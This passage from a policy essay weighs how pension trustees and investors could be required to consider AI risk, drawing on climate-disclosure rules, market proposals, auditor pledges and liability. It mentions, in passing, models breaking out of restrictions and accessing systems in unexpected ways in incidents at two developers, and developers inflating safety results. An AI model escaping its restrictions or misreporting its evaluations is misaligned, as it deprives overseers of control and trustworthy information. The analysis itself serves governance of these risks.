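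The number of accidents a company reports depends on how hard it searches for them, so the count is less objective than it looks. Suppose one developer reports 40 cases in a year of a model breaking out of its restrictions, and another reports two. The second may have safer models, or it may have fewer people reading the logs. If investors sold the first company's shares, they would teach both to search less carefully. Trustees could instead compare how quickly each developer noticed its incidents. This is somewhat more informative, but it also leaves out incidents that nobody found.

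## How a duty to consider AI risk could be written into law

Investors who question AI companies mostly do so voluntarily, and they choose the questions. Lawmakers could remove some of that freedom. The table compares four ways to do this, most of which have precedents in rules on other risks.

| Design | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply-or-explain stewardship code | Asset managers and large asset owners | Follow principles on AI, such as having a policy for votes on AI safety, or publish a reason for not doing so | Clients and the press, who can read the explanations |
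| Required policy and yearly report | Pension funds above a certain size | Assess AI risk to the fund, test the fund against scenarios, and publish what the trustees did | A pensions regulator, through fines |
| Statute on prudence | Every fiduciary the statute covers | Weigh systemic AI risk when investing and voting | Courts, when a member or regulator sues |
| Conditions on private funds | Venture and private equity funds that back frontier developers | Get safety information and contractual rights from a developer before investing | A financial regulator, or the fund's own investors |

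None of these would bind Google when it invests its own cash, or a founder who holds her own shares.

Britain has had a stewardship code since 2010, and its asset managers must say whether they commit to it and, if not, what they do instead. A government-commissioned review by John Kingman concluded in 2018 that the code was "not effective in practice", because it produced statements of policy more than results. A 2020 revision put more weight on outcomes. A code is easy to update as AI changes, and it leaves room for a fund that thinks slowing AI down would be dangerous. But a manager could comply with a code on AI risk by explaining in one sentence that it considers the risk immaterial.

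A statute could define a fiduciary's duty of prudence to include considering material risks to the whole portfolio, including those that advanced AI poses to the economy. This would go further than the draft British guidance that Conway describes, which is meant to give trustees clarity and confidence. It would also rule out a definition of "material" like ALEC's. Enforcing it would be harder, since members would usually have to prove a loss, and those with fixed pensions might be unable to sue. A regulator could act before anyone lost money. Professional Pensions' *DWP plans to bring financial stability into TPR's remit* (2026) reports that the British government wants to give the Pensions Regulator a formal role in financial stability. The plan is a response to pension schemes becoming fewer, larger and more interconnected, not to AI, but the role would give the regulator a reason to ask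 about AI.

Conditions on private funds would reach developers earlier, while they still need outside money. In the United States, such conditions would probably require an act of Congress. The SEC adopted rules in 2023 requiring private fund managers to give their investors quarterly statements and yearly audits, but a federal appeals court struck them down in June 2024 because the agency had exceeded its powers. Managers who run only venture funds are exempt from registering with the SEC as investment advisers, and Congress could make that exemption depend on safety conditions.

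### A yearly report for two funds

The model for a yearly AI report is the Occupational Pension Schemes (Climate Change Governance and Reporting) Regulations 2021. They require trustees of large British schemes to assess climate risks, test the scheme against different levels of warming, calculate four climate measures, set a target and publish the results. The Pensions Regulator can fine trustees who don't comply. In 2023 it issued its first such fine, of £5,000, to the trustee of ExxonMobil's British pension scheme for failing to publish its report on time.

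The table sketches a similar report on AI for the teachers' pension fund and for an invented venture fund.

| Part of the report | Teachers' fund ($10 billion) | Venture fund ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About $1 billion in seven AI companies, through an index fund | $100 million in one private frontier developer |
| Worst survivable scenario | A 40% fall in the portfolio costs $4 billion, and cash covers seven months of pensions | The developer fails and the fund loses $100 million |
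| Influence | A tiny fraction of the votes, which its manager casts | A board seat and a say in the next funding round |
| Action this year | How the manager voted on AI proposals, and what the trustees asked it to change | Safety terms in the investment contract, and whether the developer met them |
| Target | Every frontier developer in the portfolio publishes an outside audit by 2029 | No further money without a satisfactory audit |

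The scenario would be useful to the teachers' trustees. If their fund pays $700 million a year in pensions and holds $400 million in cash, they might decide to hold more cash.

The same exercise makes a catastrophe look like a small loss for the venture fund. Its manager can lose only $100 million, however much damage the developer does, while a developer that returns fifty times the investment would bring in $5 billion. A rule that covered only financial risk to her fund would therefore favor continuing to back a reckless company. Her report should describe what the developer does and what she has done about it. She could send the full report to the regulator and her investors, and publish a version without trade secrets.

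### What climate reporting changed

Premise 5 is that AI firms would act differently if investors weighed the risk. The nearest tests of this come from climate rules, and the most careful is of a French rule, Article 173 of a 2015 law. It required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report each year on the emissions they financed, their exposure to climate risk and their contribution to climate goals, or to explain why they couldn't. It did not apply to banks.

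Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, used that gap to estimate the law's effect. They took central bank records of who owned 5,629 fossil-fuel company shares and bonds between the end of 2013 and September 2019, and compared French institutional investors with French banks and with financial institutions in the rest of the euro area, where no such law applied. The two groups' holdings followed the same trend until the law took effect in January 2016, and then diverged.

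On average, French institutional investors ended up with 39% less in fossil-fuel securities than the comparison group's behaviour would have predicted. They had owned about €71 billion of these securities at the end of 2015, so the difference is about €28 billion. The effect was roughly twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels, such as shale gas, as for conventional oil and gas. It remained in several checks, including one that held prices constant. It appeared even though official monitors found that only half of the 48 largest institutions published something on every required topic.

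There is some doubt about whether the law caused the cut, because it took effect weeks after the Paris climate conference, and campaigners may have pressed French fund managers harder than French banks. The comparison group may also have bought some of what the French investors sold, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the French cut.

Mésonnier and Nguyen's data don't show that the €28 billion left the industry, although they describe it that way. The investors mainly cut their holdings of shares, not bonds, and selling existing shares takes no money from the company. (A company does have to find new lenders if its existing ones won't renew its bonds.) The study did not measure emissions, oil production or the cost of borrowing, and euro-area financial institutions as a group increased their fossil-fuel holdings over the period, from €377 billion to €488 billion.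 In *Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level*, Hilke, Hubert and colleagues (2021) judged that three years of the French rules had produced "mixed results", but France was already replacing the rules by then.

The same result in AI might make investors less able to help prevent a disaster. If a reporting rule led the teachers' fund to sell 39% of its $1 billion in AI shares, the fund would be slightly less exposed to a fall in AI stocks, but the votes attached to those shares would pass to buyers who might care less about a disaster. The French investors also cut their holdings 3.5 times as much in companies outside the euro area as in companies inside it. If American funds favoured domestic companies in the same way, they would cut their holdings least in the United States, where most of the frontier developers are.

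Britain's climate rules have no comparable study, but the regulator has reviewed some of the reports that pension schemes produce under them. The Pensions Regulator's *Review of climate-related disclosures by occupational pension schemes 2024* (2024) examined 30 reports, which averaged 38 pages. Some trustees had moved money into low-carbon funds, looked into green bonds or encouraged their managers to talk to the biggest emitters. Nineteen schemes had some form of net zero goal. But many reports relied on vague statements, such as that trustees "regularly" discussed climate change, and several set a target without describing how they would meet it.

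The scenario tests show problems that an AI version could repeat. Of the 30 reports, 29 included a scenario of severe warming. One pension scheme expected its funding level to fall by more than 40% in that scenario, while others expected hardly any effect. Four schemes that promise fixed pensions came out better off, because what they owed fell by more than their assets did. Analysts often assumed that members would die sooner, which reduces what a scheme owes. An AI rule would likewise count early deaths as a financial gain unless it required trustees to report deaths separately from the fund's finances. The regulator's suggestion that trustees consider describing extreme risks in words instead of numbers would also help.

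Later evidence is similar. XPS Group's *The largest UK pension schemes are substantially ahead on climate action* (2026) found that 76% of the schemes it reviewed were aiming for net zero, but their average "implied temperature rise", an estimate of how much the world would warm if every company behaved like those in the portfolio, was 2.4°C. Riddaway, a trustee, writes in *Why pension schemes need to stop reporting on climate* (2026) that schemes spend heavily on reports and comparatively little on climate solutions.

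DWP's *Impact Assessment on climate change risk* forecast a net cost to business of £6.2 million a year. It put the total effect at minus £53.6 million both for business and for society as a whole, which implies that it put no monetary value on any benefit to anyone else. On 7 December 2026 the department published a review of the rules that looks for ways to make them less burdensome, according to Professional Pensions' *DWP publishes TCFD review, outlining opportunities to reduce burdens* (2026).

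A rule on companies themselves has a better record than rules on their shareholders. In 2013 Britain began requiring its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that the companies' emissions then fell by about 8% relative to similar European companies.

### Selling shares and persuading boards

A duty to consider AI risk could still influence developers if it led investors to sell shares or press for changes, and either tactic worked. In theory, selling makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, but Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that the effect is too small to matter. By their calculation, ethical investors would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to change a targeted company's cost of capital by more than one percentage point.

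If a boycott had cut the price of Anthropic's offering by 5%, the company, which already had $131 billion in cash, would have received about $4.6 billion less from the sale.

Making capital more expensive can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that when financing costs rise for heavily polluting companies, they tend to pollute more. A company in financial trouble has an incentive to keep its old plants running instead of paying for cleaner ones. An AI developer short of money might similarly cut months of testing, which brings in no revenue.

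Lenders appear to have more influence than shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted policies against lending to coal companies, the affected companies borrowed less and became more likely to close polluting facilities. This suggests that a frontier developer's creditors might win concessions that its shareholders can't, although a coal company with few willing lenders is in a much weaker position than Anthropic is today.

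Evidence on persuasion is more encouraging. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change American companies' environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. Share prices rose after the successes and did not fall after the failures, and investors who worked together did better on environmental and social requests. But the manager chose its targets and judged its own success, and companies may have agreed mainly to changes they already planned to make.

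An 18% chance of success would not justify the $500,000 campaign described earlier if the teachers' fund paid for it alone, since that would require at least 40%. It would be more than enough if many investors shared the cost. The success rate for AI safety requests could be much lower, because founders control several of the main developers and a months-long delay costs far more than most of what that manager requested.

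Davidson Heath and colleagues found that funds that market themselves as socially responsible pick companies that already behave better but do not significantly change how companies behave. An AI reporting rule could easily have the same result, with funds moving towards the developers with the best safety documents while every developer carries on as before.

### Two proposals that rely on markets

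Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want to use financial incentives alongside regulation. They identify four ways for markets to influence AI companies: insurers can charge careless companies more, auditors can verify companies' claims, large customers can set conditions on their purchases, and investors can examine companies before investing. All four need reliable information, so the proposal depends on developers disclosing the same things in the same format.

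They describe the value of an AI investment with a standard formula:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

*RAV* is the risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return might vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. If a developer offers an expected return of 20%, with *σ* at 30% and *λ* at 0.5, the risk-adjusted value is 5%. If an audit then reveals poor security and investors raise their estimate of *σ* to 38%, the risk-adjusted value falls to 1%, and a more careful rival looks like a better investment.

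As Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, the expected value *E*(*X*) normally covers only the investor's own return. Suppose a $100 stake in a developer would otherwise grow to $120. A 1% chance that the developer causes a disaster and its shares become worthless would lower the stake's expected value by about $1.20, whether the disaster costs everyone else $1 billion or $40 trillion. In their model, better information can also make investors bolder if ignorance had been making them too cautious. Disclosure could therefore increase the money going to a dangerous developer.

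Their main example of investor influence is BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill cost the company $65 billion, and at one point BP had lost more than half its market value. They credit investors' scrutiny with improving safety and moving $5 billion a year towards renewable energy. But this pressure came after the disaster, along with prosecutions and lawsuits. In 2025, with the activist hedge fund Elliott among its shareholders, BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year and raised spending on oil and gas.

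Insurance looks more promising for disasters that people survive. Moreira Tomei and colleagues expect that large AI incidents could create a market in *catastrophe bonds*, which pay high interest but cost their buyers money if a specified disaster happens. The price of such a bond would give trustees an estimate of the disaster risk made by people with money at stake, which share prices do not provide. The price could not measure extinction risk, because nobody would be alive to settle the bond. The paper also says that market forces alone can't adequately protect society.

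In a 2026 Irish Examiner article, *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, Alex Friedman, co-founder of the data company Novata, calls for a compact among sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments. Together, these investors manage more than $75 trillion. Members would agree on a core set of measures and require them from every asset manager they hire. An independent non-profit would combine the results and publish benchmarks, and members would disclose how they compared. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits to get members' capital.

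Friedman's proposal is the closer of the two to a binding condition on developers, and applying it through asset managers would reach venture funds without new legislation. It also fits the universal owner's interest in preventing losses across the whole economy. But most of the $75 trillion is in assets that members already own. The compact's power would depend on how much new money a developer needed from members, and companies such as Google and Nvidia could supply much of that money instead.

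His precedents are mixed. The Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code for American companies in apartheid South Africa, won support from large investors. But Friedman notes that Leon Sullivan himself renounced them ten years later and called for a full boycott. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that the investor boycott had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African business. The boycott may have influenced politics more than finance.

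Friedman also says the compact would carry no antitrust risk, because it would resemble the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a non-profit that American insurers set up in 1971 to pool data on their losses. ISO is the wrong precedent for that claim, because in 1988 a group of American states began suing it and several insurers for allegedly conspiring to restrict the liability cover that businesses could buy. The Supreme Court let claims go forward in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), and the defendants later settled. Pooling data is fairly safe, but a joint agreement to deny money to companies that fail an audit looks much more like a boycott. Members would be safer using the shared data to make their own decisions, though a developer could then more easily play one fund off against another.

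### What outside auditors could supply

Under each of these designs, trustees need to know which AI companies they own, directly or through other funds. They also need evidence of how well each developer controls its models and some estimate of the damage a failure would do to the rest of the economy. Asset managers can supply the list of holdings, and economists could attempt the estimate of damage. The evidence about controls has to come from inside the developers and is the hardest for investors to get.

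The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to a timetable. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

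The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Models did so in the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a competent audit could answer several of Calvello's questions. An auditor can also examine a company's secrets and publish a conclusion without revealing them, which would get around a problem that Moreira Tomei and colleagues discuss.

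But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments in the White House statement requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Microsoft and Amazon, in which the teachers' fund also owns shares, are not among the six companies that made the pledges.

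Investors can rely on financial audits partly because auditors follow common standards and somebody checks their work. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No equivalent board inspects AI safety auditors, who will be paid by the companies they examine. President Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and it could inspect these auditors if he gave it the authority.

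Standards matter because a developer can make its models look better than they are. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite research documenting 43 questionable practices in how AI researchers report results. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had run its tests would miss most of these practices. For an audit to be useful to the teachers' trustees, the auditor would need to state what access it had, what it tried and failed to break, which problems the company has fixed, and which models it never tested. Investors could ask for this before the companies sign their auditors' contracts, when the terms are easiest to change.

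### Safety rules and liability

The main objection to all four designs is that a government worried about AI could regulate it directly. For example, it could pass a law requiring developers to test their models for several more months. A safety law would bind both private developers and Delaware boards, whoever controls the votes. Investors wouldn't need to form a coalition, pay for a campaign or worry that they were organising a boycott.

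Making developers pay for the harm they cause is another direct method. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even if no regulator knows which precautions it should take. But liability is weakest for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it has. Safety rules are therefore especially important for preventing those disasters, although they apply only to developers in countries that adopt and enforce them.

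Supporters of investor duties can reply that these duties would make the direct measures work better. Suppose a law makes an AI developer liable for damage to third parties, and the developer has a 2% chance each year of owing $200 billion. The expected cost is $4 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, its present value is about $80 billion, or about 5% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. If investors don't know about this cost, the shares will be too expensive and the company will raise money too easily. A duty to investigate AI risk could help the share price reflect the cost before anyone is hurt, which would give managers an immediate reason to reduce that cost.

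This reply is sound only if the liability law is in place. Without it, third parties would bear the $4 billion cost, and an analyst who studied only the developer's finances would correctly leave it out. Investor duties can strengthen a safety law or a liability rule, but they are a poor substitute for either.

Direct rules can also give investors information they lack. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth $1.5 trillion, but investors who read the frameworks could add pressure by voting against directors or demanding better terms on a loan.

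The evidence from climate policy is mixed on whether investor duties distract people from regulation. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in 2019 that people were less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" towards green energy, though the effect shrank when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), Florian Heeb and colleagues gave Swiss participants a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund before a referendum on a climate law, and found that this did not reduce their support for political action.

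Lawmakers' time is a more serious constraint than voters' attention. In the United States, a statute on prudence would restart the political fight over ESG, and passing it could take as much effort as passing a safety law that would do more. Requiring a yearly report would take less effort where a regulator already has the power to do so, and the report could also cover lobbying. If the teachers' fund had to disclose whether the AI companies it invests in were spending money to defeat safety laws, its members would learn about lobbying that a 38-page risk assessment could easily leave out.
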